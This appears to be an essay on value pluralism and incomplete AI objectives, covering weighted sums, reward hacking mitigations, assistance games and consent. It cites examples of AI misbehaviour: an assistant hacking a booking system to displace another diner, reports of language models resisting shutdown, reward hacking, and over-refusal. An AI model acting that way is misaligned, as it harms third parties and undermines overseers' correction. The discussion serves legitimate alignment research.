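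Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they work in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone hopeless. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks one small step along the series can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. (Someone who favours the vagueness reply may distrust this. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald either, but pulling out all of them does.)

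The dispute matters less to someone building a machine. If the problem is ignorance, one score is correct but nobody knows which. If the problem is vagueness, many scores are acceptable. If Chang is right, no score is. In all three cases, scores of 70.1 for law and 70 for the other career would not justify a confident recommendation of law.

### What one score can represent

A single score can still reflect more than one value. Wang gives the example of a shopper who buys apples and oranges. If the shopper can rank every possible basket, and the ranking never goes round in a circle, an economist can number the baskets so that preferred ones get higher numbers. This numbering is called a *utility function*. A basket of three apples and four oranges might get the same number as a basket of one apple and seven oranges, if the shopper likes them equally. The number records only the basket's place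 in the ranking, not an amount of anything in the fruit. Someone with many separate values can therefore have a utility function too, as long as they can rank every pair of options.

People can often rank options that involve very different values. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Williams called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people can weigh two considerations only in terms of a third. A city council can decide whether a handsome bridge is worth the extra cost without first converting beauty into money. Some pluralists attribute this ability to practical wisdom, which lets a good judge simply see what to do, but that gives a programmer very little guidance.

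Another reply in favour of scores is that people have to choose anyway. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. Sending livers further gives very sick patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but long journeys damage the organs. The researchers identified the policies on the *Pareto frontier*, where improving one outcome always means making another worse, and left policymakers to choose among them.

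Spizzirri objects that keeping the objectives separate only postpones the problem. To act, a system still has to weight them implicitly, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical.

This is a real difficulty, but having to choose doesn't show that one option was better. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. The second standard allows the young woman to reasonably choose either career. If she becomes a lawyer, an observer who concludes that law scored higher is assuming that she had a score for each career.

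But her freedom to take either career could cost her money, just as a series of swaps could cost Dorst's student a dollar. After choosing music over law, she might switch to a slightly worse legal career, then to a slightly worse musical career, and then pay £100 to get her original musical career back. Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to conclude that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options.

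In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) prefer a reply by Elliott Thornley. The person facing the loss can avoid it by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, a rule like the one that would protect Dorst's student. Gustafsson would object that a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, not on past offers. But people often do let past choices count, and a machine can easily keep a record of what it has refused.

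### What weighted sums leave out

Designers often combine values by adding them up:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each *v* measures how well an option does on one value, and each *w* is that value's weight. Self-driving cars commonly choose their path using a sum of this kind, which covers safety, comfort, progress, energy use and staying centered in the lane. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights reflect a defensible view of how to distribute risk on the road.

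Weighted sums can't represent all the preferences that utility functions can. Suppose a town is deciding how to use some land and scores each plan from 0 to 10 for homes and for parkland.

| Plan | Homes | Parkland |
|---|---|---|
| All homes | 10 | 0 |
| All parkland | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

Many residents might prefer the third plan, and neither of the others beats it on both counts, but no weighted sum will choose it. With weights of one half, the plans score 5, 5 and 4. Shifting weight towards homes raises the first plan's score, and shifting it towards parkland raises the second's, while the third always scores 4. Multiplying the two columns instead gives 0, 0 and 16, so a single number can favour the third plan. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, point out that this limitation of weighted sums affects AI training. Where the Pareto frontier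 bends inwards, as it does here, a weighted sum misses the options in the bend.

Bao and colleagues worry that a high score on one value can hide a serious failure on another. If an assistant's training reward adds scores for helpfulness and safety, a sufficiently helpful answer can earn a high reward despite a serious breach of safety. Giving safety more weight makes this rarer but also makes the assistant refuse more harmless requests because of tiny risks.

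Some people think one value should always come first. A hospital might hold that speed matters only when choosing between systems that protect patients' privacy equally well. A larger weight on privacy can't guarantee this, for the same reason that no weight could express the Yavapai's refusal to trade their land for flood control. For priorities like this, Bao and colleagues recommend strict orderings or constraints instead.

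Weighted sums also ignore balance. Chang argues that adding pleasure to a life and changing nothing else can make the life worse, if it then has too much pleasure relative to everything else. But if pleasure has any positive weight, adding more of it always raises the weighted sum.

A better formula could solve these problems, as multiplying the columns did for the town. But no formula that gives each option a single number can avoid the small-improvement argument, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

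### Using several utility functions at once

An alternative is to keep a set of utility functions and treat one option as better than another only if every function in the set agrees. If the functions disagree, the options are incomparable. Two functions are enough to describe the choice between law and music, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to art.

| Career | First function | Second function |
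|---|---|---|
| Law | 72 | 68 |
| Law with £500 more | 72.1 | 68.1 |
| Music | 69 | 73 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal career above the original one, but only one ranks either legal career above music. So the extra £500 makes the legal career better without determining whether she should choose it over music.

It would be a mistake to average the two functions as if they were rival guesses about one true score. The averages are 70 for law, 70.1 for law with the extra money and 71 for music, so averaging restores a complete ranking and puts music first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention functions that give each option a range instead of a single number. A range is simpler than a set of functions but loses some information. The ranges for the two legal careers, 68 to 72 and 68.1 to 72.1, overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from them that the extra money is an improvement.

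Sets also help with a puzzle about risk from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose you find holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona incomparable, and you can choose between two tickets whose prizes depend on a coin toss. The first gives you Lisbon and €50 on heads, and Barcelona and €50 on tails. The second gives you Barcelona on heads and Lisbon on tails, with no money. The first ticket looks better, since it offers the same chance of each city plus €50. But whichever way the coin lands, the first ticket's result isn't better than the second's, because adding €50 to one city doesn't make it better than the other.

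Hare thinks you should take the ticket with the money. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same choice. The functions may rank the two cities differently, but both tickets offer an equal chance of each city, so the ticket with the extra €50 has a higher average utility under every function.

The designer still has to decide which functions belong in the set. With too few, the machine will treat some hard choices as settled, and with too many, it will be able to rank almost nothing. A Pareto frontier has the second problem. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, because the cake is better in one respect. The frontier therefore can't distinguish a hard choice from an extremely easy one. A set of functions can, but only if the designer leaves out any function that scores outcomes by cake alone.

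### Preferences in place of values

AI developers mostly avoid these questions by training on preferences, for example by fitting a reward model to people's choices between answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this approach *preferentist* and argue that it wrongly treats preferences as people's values, when they are a product of those values. People construct their preferences from reasons. For example, two raters may both prefer the shorter of two answers, one because she is in a hurry and the other because he thinks the longer answer is misleading. The recorded preference is the same, but they would disagree if the short answer were the misleading one.

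Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Someone thinking of emigrating might have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They first judge each country separately on freedom and on security. Then they combine these judgments as far as they can, which may leave the two countries unranked. Finally, they choose. A utility function does not allow for options to be left unranked, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences.

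An AI system with a complete ranking might steer people towards the career or kind of society it ranked higher before they had formed their own preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer systems to follow standards suited to their role, such as what makes a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

They acknowledge that a score, such as a utility function, is compact and can guide choices nobody has considered before, whereas a long list of comparisons gives little guidance about anything not on it. They also think people are usually willing to trade off their values within a single narrow task. So a score may be fine for choosing a delivery route but a bad basis for advice on whether to emigrate.

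### How 94 alignment papers treated values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied how common this approach is. They began with four influential papers, most of them about training language models on human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

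| What the papers did | Share of papers | How often readers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% |

This is partly because Smart and colleagues chose papers that build on training from human feedback, which were always likely to use preferences and maximise a reward. They call the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. The sample also ends in 2024, and the field has changed quickly since then.

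Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between readers at about 85 per cent, but the 15 figures they list average 70 per cent. The readers agreed much less on some questions, and only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, which is not much better than chance.

The papers may be more to blame for this than the readers, because training a model on a single reward doesn't show whether the reward represents one value or summarises many. Smart and colleagues argue that using preferences in this way commits researchers to monism, among other things. That seems too strong. The mathematics commits them to ranking every pair of options, which is a strong assumption, but Wang's shopper can rank every pair while caring separately about apples and oranges.

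### Pooled ratings and pluralistic alignment

Combining many people's preferences creates a further problem, because they may be judging by different criteria. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell called such differences *hidden context* when the data doesn't record them. Suppose 70 raters judge answers by helpfulness and 30 by safety. The 70 think answer A is one point better than answer B, and the 30 think it is ten points worse. On average, A is 2.3 points worse. But the raters record only which answer they prefer, so A wins by 70 to 30 and the reward model learns to score it higher.

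Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with many answers, this kind of training ranks each one by how often it would beat the others. This voting rule is called the *Borda count*, and the developers may not know they have adopted it. They suggested predicting a range of scores for each answer, because a wide range is a sign that people may have judged the answer by different standards. The problem can also arise with a single rater, who might judge by helpfulness in one comparison and by safety in the next.

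Other researchers want assistants to reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away, an aim called *pluralistic alignment*. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described several forms of it in 2024. Suppose a user asks whether to move an elderly father into a care home. An assistant with *Overton pluralism* sets out the range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.) A *steerable* assistant answers from whatever viewpoint the user requests, such as a particular religion's. A *distributional* assistant gives each answer as often as a given population would, so if 60 per cent of that population favour the care home, it recommends it 60 per cent of the time.

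These ideas suit an assistant that only talks, but they are less useful for an agent that has to act. An agent managing a family's belongings can't sell 60 per cent of a ring, and selling it with a probability of 60 per cent would satisfy nobody. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints count as reasonable and which population to match.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) adds that developers often fix the categories before they ask for anyone's opinion. Participants had more say than usual in one project on designing inclusive public spaces, where they proposed 634 concepts and reduced them in workshops to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. They then compared pairs of images, and the researchers used majority voting to turn the comparisons into training data for an image generator. People favoured the trained model's images more often than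 the original model's, but many comparisons were neutral.

Mushkani points out that a neutral answer might mean that two images' advantages balance, that the images don't show enough to judge, or that people disagree in a way that nobody should force into a single preference. The "neutral" label doesn't record which of these applies, and someone looking for options on a par would need to know.

### Chang's parity model

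In 2025, Chang was developing a proposal to build machines that recognise when options are on a par. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models, and gives recruitment as an example. Software compares job applicants on criteria the employer has chosen. If one applicant is more productive and another more creative, and neither is better overall, the software flags the choice for the hiring committee. The committee discusses which quality matters more in this case, and its answer also changes how the software compares later applicants.

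On this view, the committee creates part of the weighting by deciding, so the software could not have discovered that part beforehand. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI illustrates the idea with someone who finds Tom, Dick and Harry on a par as partners. If she commits herself to Harry, she makes him the best partner for her, but if she drifts into a relationship with him without committing, the three men remain on a par. Chang thinks machines can't make such commitments for people.

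The committee may not be honest with itself. If its members preferred the first applicant because he went to their university, but said afterwards that they valued productivity, the software would apply that invented priority to every later applicant.

Chang and Wang disagree about when a machine may choose at random. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that the fact that options are on a par never makes it permissible to choose between them by flipping a coin. Wang thinks a coin toss would be wrong for Sartre's student but appropriate for someone choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Wang seems right about the holiday, and a machine that flagged every such choice would soon become tiresome. A machine would therefore need to judge how much a choice matters as well as whether it is hard.

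Wang also notes that chat assistants can already tell users that a choice is hard, which complicates Chang's claim that current technology has no room for hard choices. But many automated systems have no time to consult anyone. A self-driving car has to pick a new path repeatedly, and its passengers can't deliberate about each one, so the weights its engineers chose in testing will usually determine how much risk a cyclist bears so that its passengers have a smoother ride.

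## Ways to limit harm from an incomplete objective

A designer who can't find the right score still has to give the machine some objective. Researchers have proposed several ways to make an incomplete objective less dangerous. Most restrict what the machine may change or have it get more information from people.

### Holding everything else fixed

The simplest remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. If the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, and the proxy scores the other attributes exactly as true utility would with those values, then the proxy equals true utility in every state the robot can reach (Proposition 2). Raising the proxy therefore always raises true utility.

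If the recommender described earlier could not change diversity or well-being, it would stop once it had used up the slack in its budget. True utility would stay at 19.48, close to the maximum of 20, whereas it ended at 14.14 without the restriction.

The designer has to protect things nobody has listed, so practical methods penalise large changes in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such methods. *Relative reachability* penalises actions that make it harder for the agent to reach other desirable states later. Selling the ring would incur a large penalty because the assistant might never get it back, whereas it can easily move savings back to the old account. *Attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them. The idea is that an action that greatly affects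 many other goals probably greatly affects the true objective too.

With either method, the agent maximises its reward minus λ times the penalty, and someone has to choose λ. Suppose selling the ring earns £300 and has a penalty of 10 points, while selling the exercise bike earns £100 and has a penalty of 3. The assistant will keep the ring and sell the bike only if λ is between £30 and about £33 per point. *Calibrating Conservatism* replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the system runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

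General penalties for changing things don't match what people object to. An assistant could be penalised for throwing out rotten food, because that is irreversible, even though nobody objects to it. Replacing someone's ring with a jeweller's copy might incur almost no penalty, even if the owner would object. A family that can't pay for food also has little reason to want an assistant that keeps things roughly as they are.

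### Revising the proxy as conditions change

A person can also give the robot a new proxy from time to time. In their Theorem 3, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility an attribute gives for the resources spent on it. Near the starting state, any increase in this proxy raises true utility, because resources move to attributes where they add more.

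By this standard, the recommender's designers began with the right proxy. Revenue and engagement had sensitivities of 1/2 and 1/6, compared with 1/12 each for diversity and well-being. The designers erred by keeping that proxy after all four attributes had reached 5.

The theorem requires an *efficient* robot, which lowers an attribute the proxy omits only in order to raise one it includes. A wasteful robot could destroy content diversity for a tiny gain in revenue as soon as it started, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. Proposition 4 also requires the robot to move slowly enough that it doesn't leave the region where the proxy works before the person next checks on it.

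These results guarantee improvement but not the best outcome. To reach the best outcome, Proposition 5 combines both remedies. At each step, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. The table applies this to the recommender, with each proxy optimized as far as possible.

| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
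|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue, diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Engagement, well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that this requires people to measure what they couldn't measure before. The second proxy in the table includes community well-being, which the designers had left out because it was hard to measure. Choosing each pair also requires knowing the sensitivities, which depend on true utility, and anyone who knew all this would hardly need a proxy.

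Neth prefers a weaker rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the machine pursue it, and stop it when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, not how much of it there is. The rule doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because things may get worse from the first step.

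It can be hard to tell whether a system is making people better or worse off, because harm may appear months later or have another cause. If community well-being falls during a bitter election, a ranking system might be making things worse or helping slightly. The machine also has to let people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting a machine to accept shutdown is easier than finding the best proxy for every state.

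Stopping works for gradual losses but can't undo a sudden one. For example, the collector may have melted down the owner's ring before she notices it is missing.

### Treating the objective as evidence

The family gave their instruction with savings accounts and unused subscriptions in mind. "Raise our wealth" was a good instruction for those cases, but it's poor evidence of what they want done with a grandmother's ring. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built this thought into a robot. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations the designer considered:

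P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in those situations, and β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards could plausibly have led the designer to choose the stated one.

In their experiment, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but the test maps also contain lava, which she forgot about. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the robot can't conclude that she doesn't mind lava. It therefore chooses a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible rewards. (If it maximised the average reward instead, it would ignore its own uncertainty.)

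The robot reliably avoided lava in the simplest tests. It did less well when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. It then had to infer the reward from behaviour planned over the sorted squares, which made it harder to find a reward that matched this behaviour and to estimate how uncertain that reward was. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this.

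*Assistance games* make asking the person questions part of the machine's task. The person and the machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about it from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary training on human feedback, which rewards single answers that people rate highly and so discourages assistants from asking clarifying questions.

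Suppose the assistant estimates a 10 per cent chance that the owner is attached to the ring and values it at £5,000. Otherwise, she values it at the insurer's figure of £1,200. The collector offers £1,500, and answering a question takes £10 worth of her time and attention.

| Action | Not attached (90%) | Attached (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | +£300 | −£3,500 | −£80 |
| Keep | £0 | £0 | £0 |
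| Ask, then do as she says | +£290 | −£10 | +£260 |

Asking is best by a wide margin. It is better than selling without asking whenever the chance of attachment is above about 0.3 per cent, so the assistant would ask about most jewellery but perhaps not about the exercise bike. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar approach, which includes the burden on the user of reading a question, answering it, and having the assistant take the wrong action.

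### When the machine has the wrong model of the person

Suppose the assistant asks and the owner doesn't reply for a day. What it should infer from the silence depends on how it expects people to behave, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of assistance games. If it believes that half of unattached owners would ignore the question but only 1 per cent of attached owners would, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the owner is attached to the ring from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Selling now is then worth £292 on average and asking again £289, so the assistant sells the ring.

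But the owner was on a long flight and would have missed the message however she felt about the ring. An assistant that understood this would have kept its estimate at 10 per cent and waited. The faulty assistant's objective included her attachment to the ring, and it asked the right question, but it took her silence as permission because its model of her was wrong.

A machine can go wrong earlier if it never considers the relevant value. An assistant that gives attachment a probability of zero has no reason to ask about it, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise that probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the possible rewards it considers include a reasonable approximation to the true one.

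People can also give misleading feedback because they see only part of what happened. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) imagines a user asking an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives the assistant a thumbs-up.

Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a beautiful house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. A current language model could probably infer that the house of cards has sentimental value. Dragan is now concerned that developers have no reliable way to make such information part of the model's objective, and that a model's answers to moral questions may reverse when the wording changes.

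Agents also don't necessarily learn to ask for clarification. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports tests in which it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask, and the paper concludes, in line with earlier work, that agents need positive examples of asking.

### Optimising less

A developer who can't improve the objective can still limit how hard the agent pursues it. One method is to penalise the agent for departing from ordinary baseline behaviour, as in the diabetes experiment. *Correlated Proxies* proves that such a penalty can prevent an agent from doing worse than the baseline, provided the penalty applies to the situations the agent brings about and not just to its actions. How strong the penalty must be depends on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. The table gives the best results for both kinds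 of penalty, and higher scores are better.

| Setting | Baseline | Penalty on unusual actions | Penalty on unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the traffic and diabetes simulators, the penalty on situations achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only about a fifth. The proxy there omits political cost, and staying near ordinary policies kept the agent away from extremes but gave it no information about that cost. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, and someone without the true reward would have to guess which was best.

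*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more pessimistic approach, training the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In all five environments tested, the resulting agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the earlier method. This can help limit the harm from a very bad omission, but the developer has to assume a value for the correlation.

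In language-model training, the baseline is usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested resetting the baseline to the current model at intervals. In theory, resetting it *k* times should have the same effect as making the penalty *k* times weaker. Reward-model scores were roughly the same, but the true reward was significantly higher than after one long stage of training. The paper attributes this to the path training takes, which the theory ignores.

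Early stopping ends training before the proxy diverges too far from the true objective, but it requires choosing when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide. The resulting model won more comparisons than one trained with the usual penalty for moving away from the baseline. However, GPT-4 judged the comparisons and the model was Llama 2, which is now very old, so the result is only modest evidence about current systems.

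Both methods can prevent real improvements. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generators, notes that a heavy penalty can slow progress on the true objective as well as the proxy, and that early stopping may end training too soon.

Developers can also use several proxies at once, although combined reward models often share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that combining reward models works better when they differ from the start of training rather than only in the final stage, but that even the more varied groups don't eliminate reward hacking. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss a value that nobody can measure. The family could have its assistant raise household wealth, income and credit score together, and all three would still omit the ring's tie to a dead grandmother.

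### Asking for consent

A veto requires an assistant to get approval even when its own estimates favour acting without asking, as they can in an assistance game. Suppose an assistant may not sell a person's belongings without her clear approval. If it considers selling her ring while she is on a long flight and can't be reached, it has to wait. She can then refuse the sale, even if her reason for keeping the ring is not in the objective.

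A list can provide some of the same protection with fewer interruptions. If the family lists what is not for sale, they will probably forget something, and the assistant may sell it. Listing what is for sale is much safer, because a forgotten exercise bike only stays in the shed for another year. In Project Deal, the sellers had chosen the items, and the agents needed no approval for individual trades.

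If an assistant makes 300 small decisions a month and each needs a minute of someone's attention, approvals take five hours. People would soon approve requests without reading them, and then the veto would protect very little. The family could require approval only for decisions that are hard to undo, such as selling anything they have owned for more than a year, which might leave four requests a month. But this wouldn't stop an assistant from filling one free evening after another with paid overtime, since each of those decisions is small and easy to reverse. A monthly review of total overtime would help.

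Consent protects people only if they know what they are agreeing to, so the description of a proposed action matters too. Someone who would refuse to sell her grandmother's ring might say yes to "Sell unused jewellery for a £300 gain?"

When several people must all consent to a decision, each can hold out for more money, as the landowners could in the road example. Requiring only three-quarters of them to agree, as the Fort Laramie Treaty did for the Sioux, reduces this problem. With ten owners, eight would have to agree, so no single owner could block the road. But two could lose their land against their will, and they might be the two who cared about it most.

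Consent from the owners doesn't protect anyone else either. The ring's owner may agree to a sale that upsets a sister who expected to inherit it. Giving everyone affected a veto favours people who are content with things as they are. In Phoenix, if every proposal had been blocked, people who needed flood protection would have gone on being flooded. Vetoes seem best suited to decisions that mainly concern one person's own belongings and can wait a few days. For a dam or a waste store, a veto can protect a small community from a serious loss, but it may also badly harm other people.

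### Refining values before choosing

Sometimes people can't say what they want because they haven't looked closely enough at their options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first, anything one gains seems to be the other's loss. Then they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so each can have the part they want.

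London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*, and model it as splitting one option into more specific versions. Suppose an option seems worth 10, but you expect that after some thought you will find one version worth 14 and another worth 6, each equally likely if you don't choose between them. The average is still 10, but you can now pick the version worth 14. Their Theorem 4 shows more generally that refining your best option has a positive expected value whenever its versions might differ in value, because the better of two unequal versions is always worth more than their average.

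Thinking also takes time. Theorem 7 applies when each round of refinement loses the same amount of value to delay and has a smaller expected gain than the last. The best policy is then to continue while the next round's expected gain is at least as large as that loss. If three rounds would gain 4, 2 and 1, and each loses 1.5 to delay, the best policy is to stop after two, with a net gain of 3.

Refinement may even remove the need to weigh one value against another. The ring's owner could sell it to the collector, which would earn her £300 but lose the tie to her grandmother, or leave it in a drawer, which would keep the tie but earn her nothing. Suppose, though, that a museum would pay £400 to borrow the ring and display it under her grandmother's name, and she would like that at least as much as having it in a drawer. Lending is then better than selling on both counts, so she doesn't have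 to decide how much money the tie is worth. By Theorem 9, refinement has some chance of finding such an option, as long as the person's uncertainty allows for one. The comparison of dams in Arizona worked partly this way, since planners found they could get much of the flood control without flooding the Yavapai's land.

The theorems depend on a *reflection principle*: your present valuation of an option must equal the value you expect to give it after more thought. Someone who already suspects that a plan will seem worse after more thought doesn't satisfy this. You also need to be able to choose which version of the option happens. The owner can consider separately a collector who will treasure the ring and one who will melt it down, but this helps her only if she can tell which kind she is dealing with.

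When an AI system has an incomplete objective, it also matters whose values the system refines. An assistant whose only objective is household wealth could compare many ways to sell the ring, but it would find only better prices. It could still help by finding the museum and telling the owner about the offer, but she would have to judge whether lending the ring preserved what she cared about.
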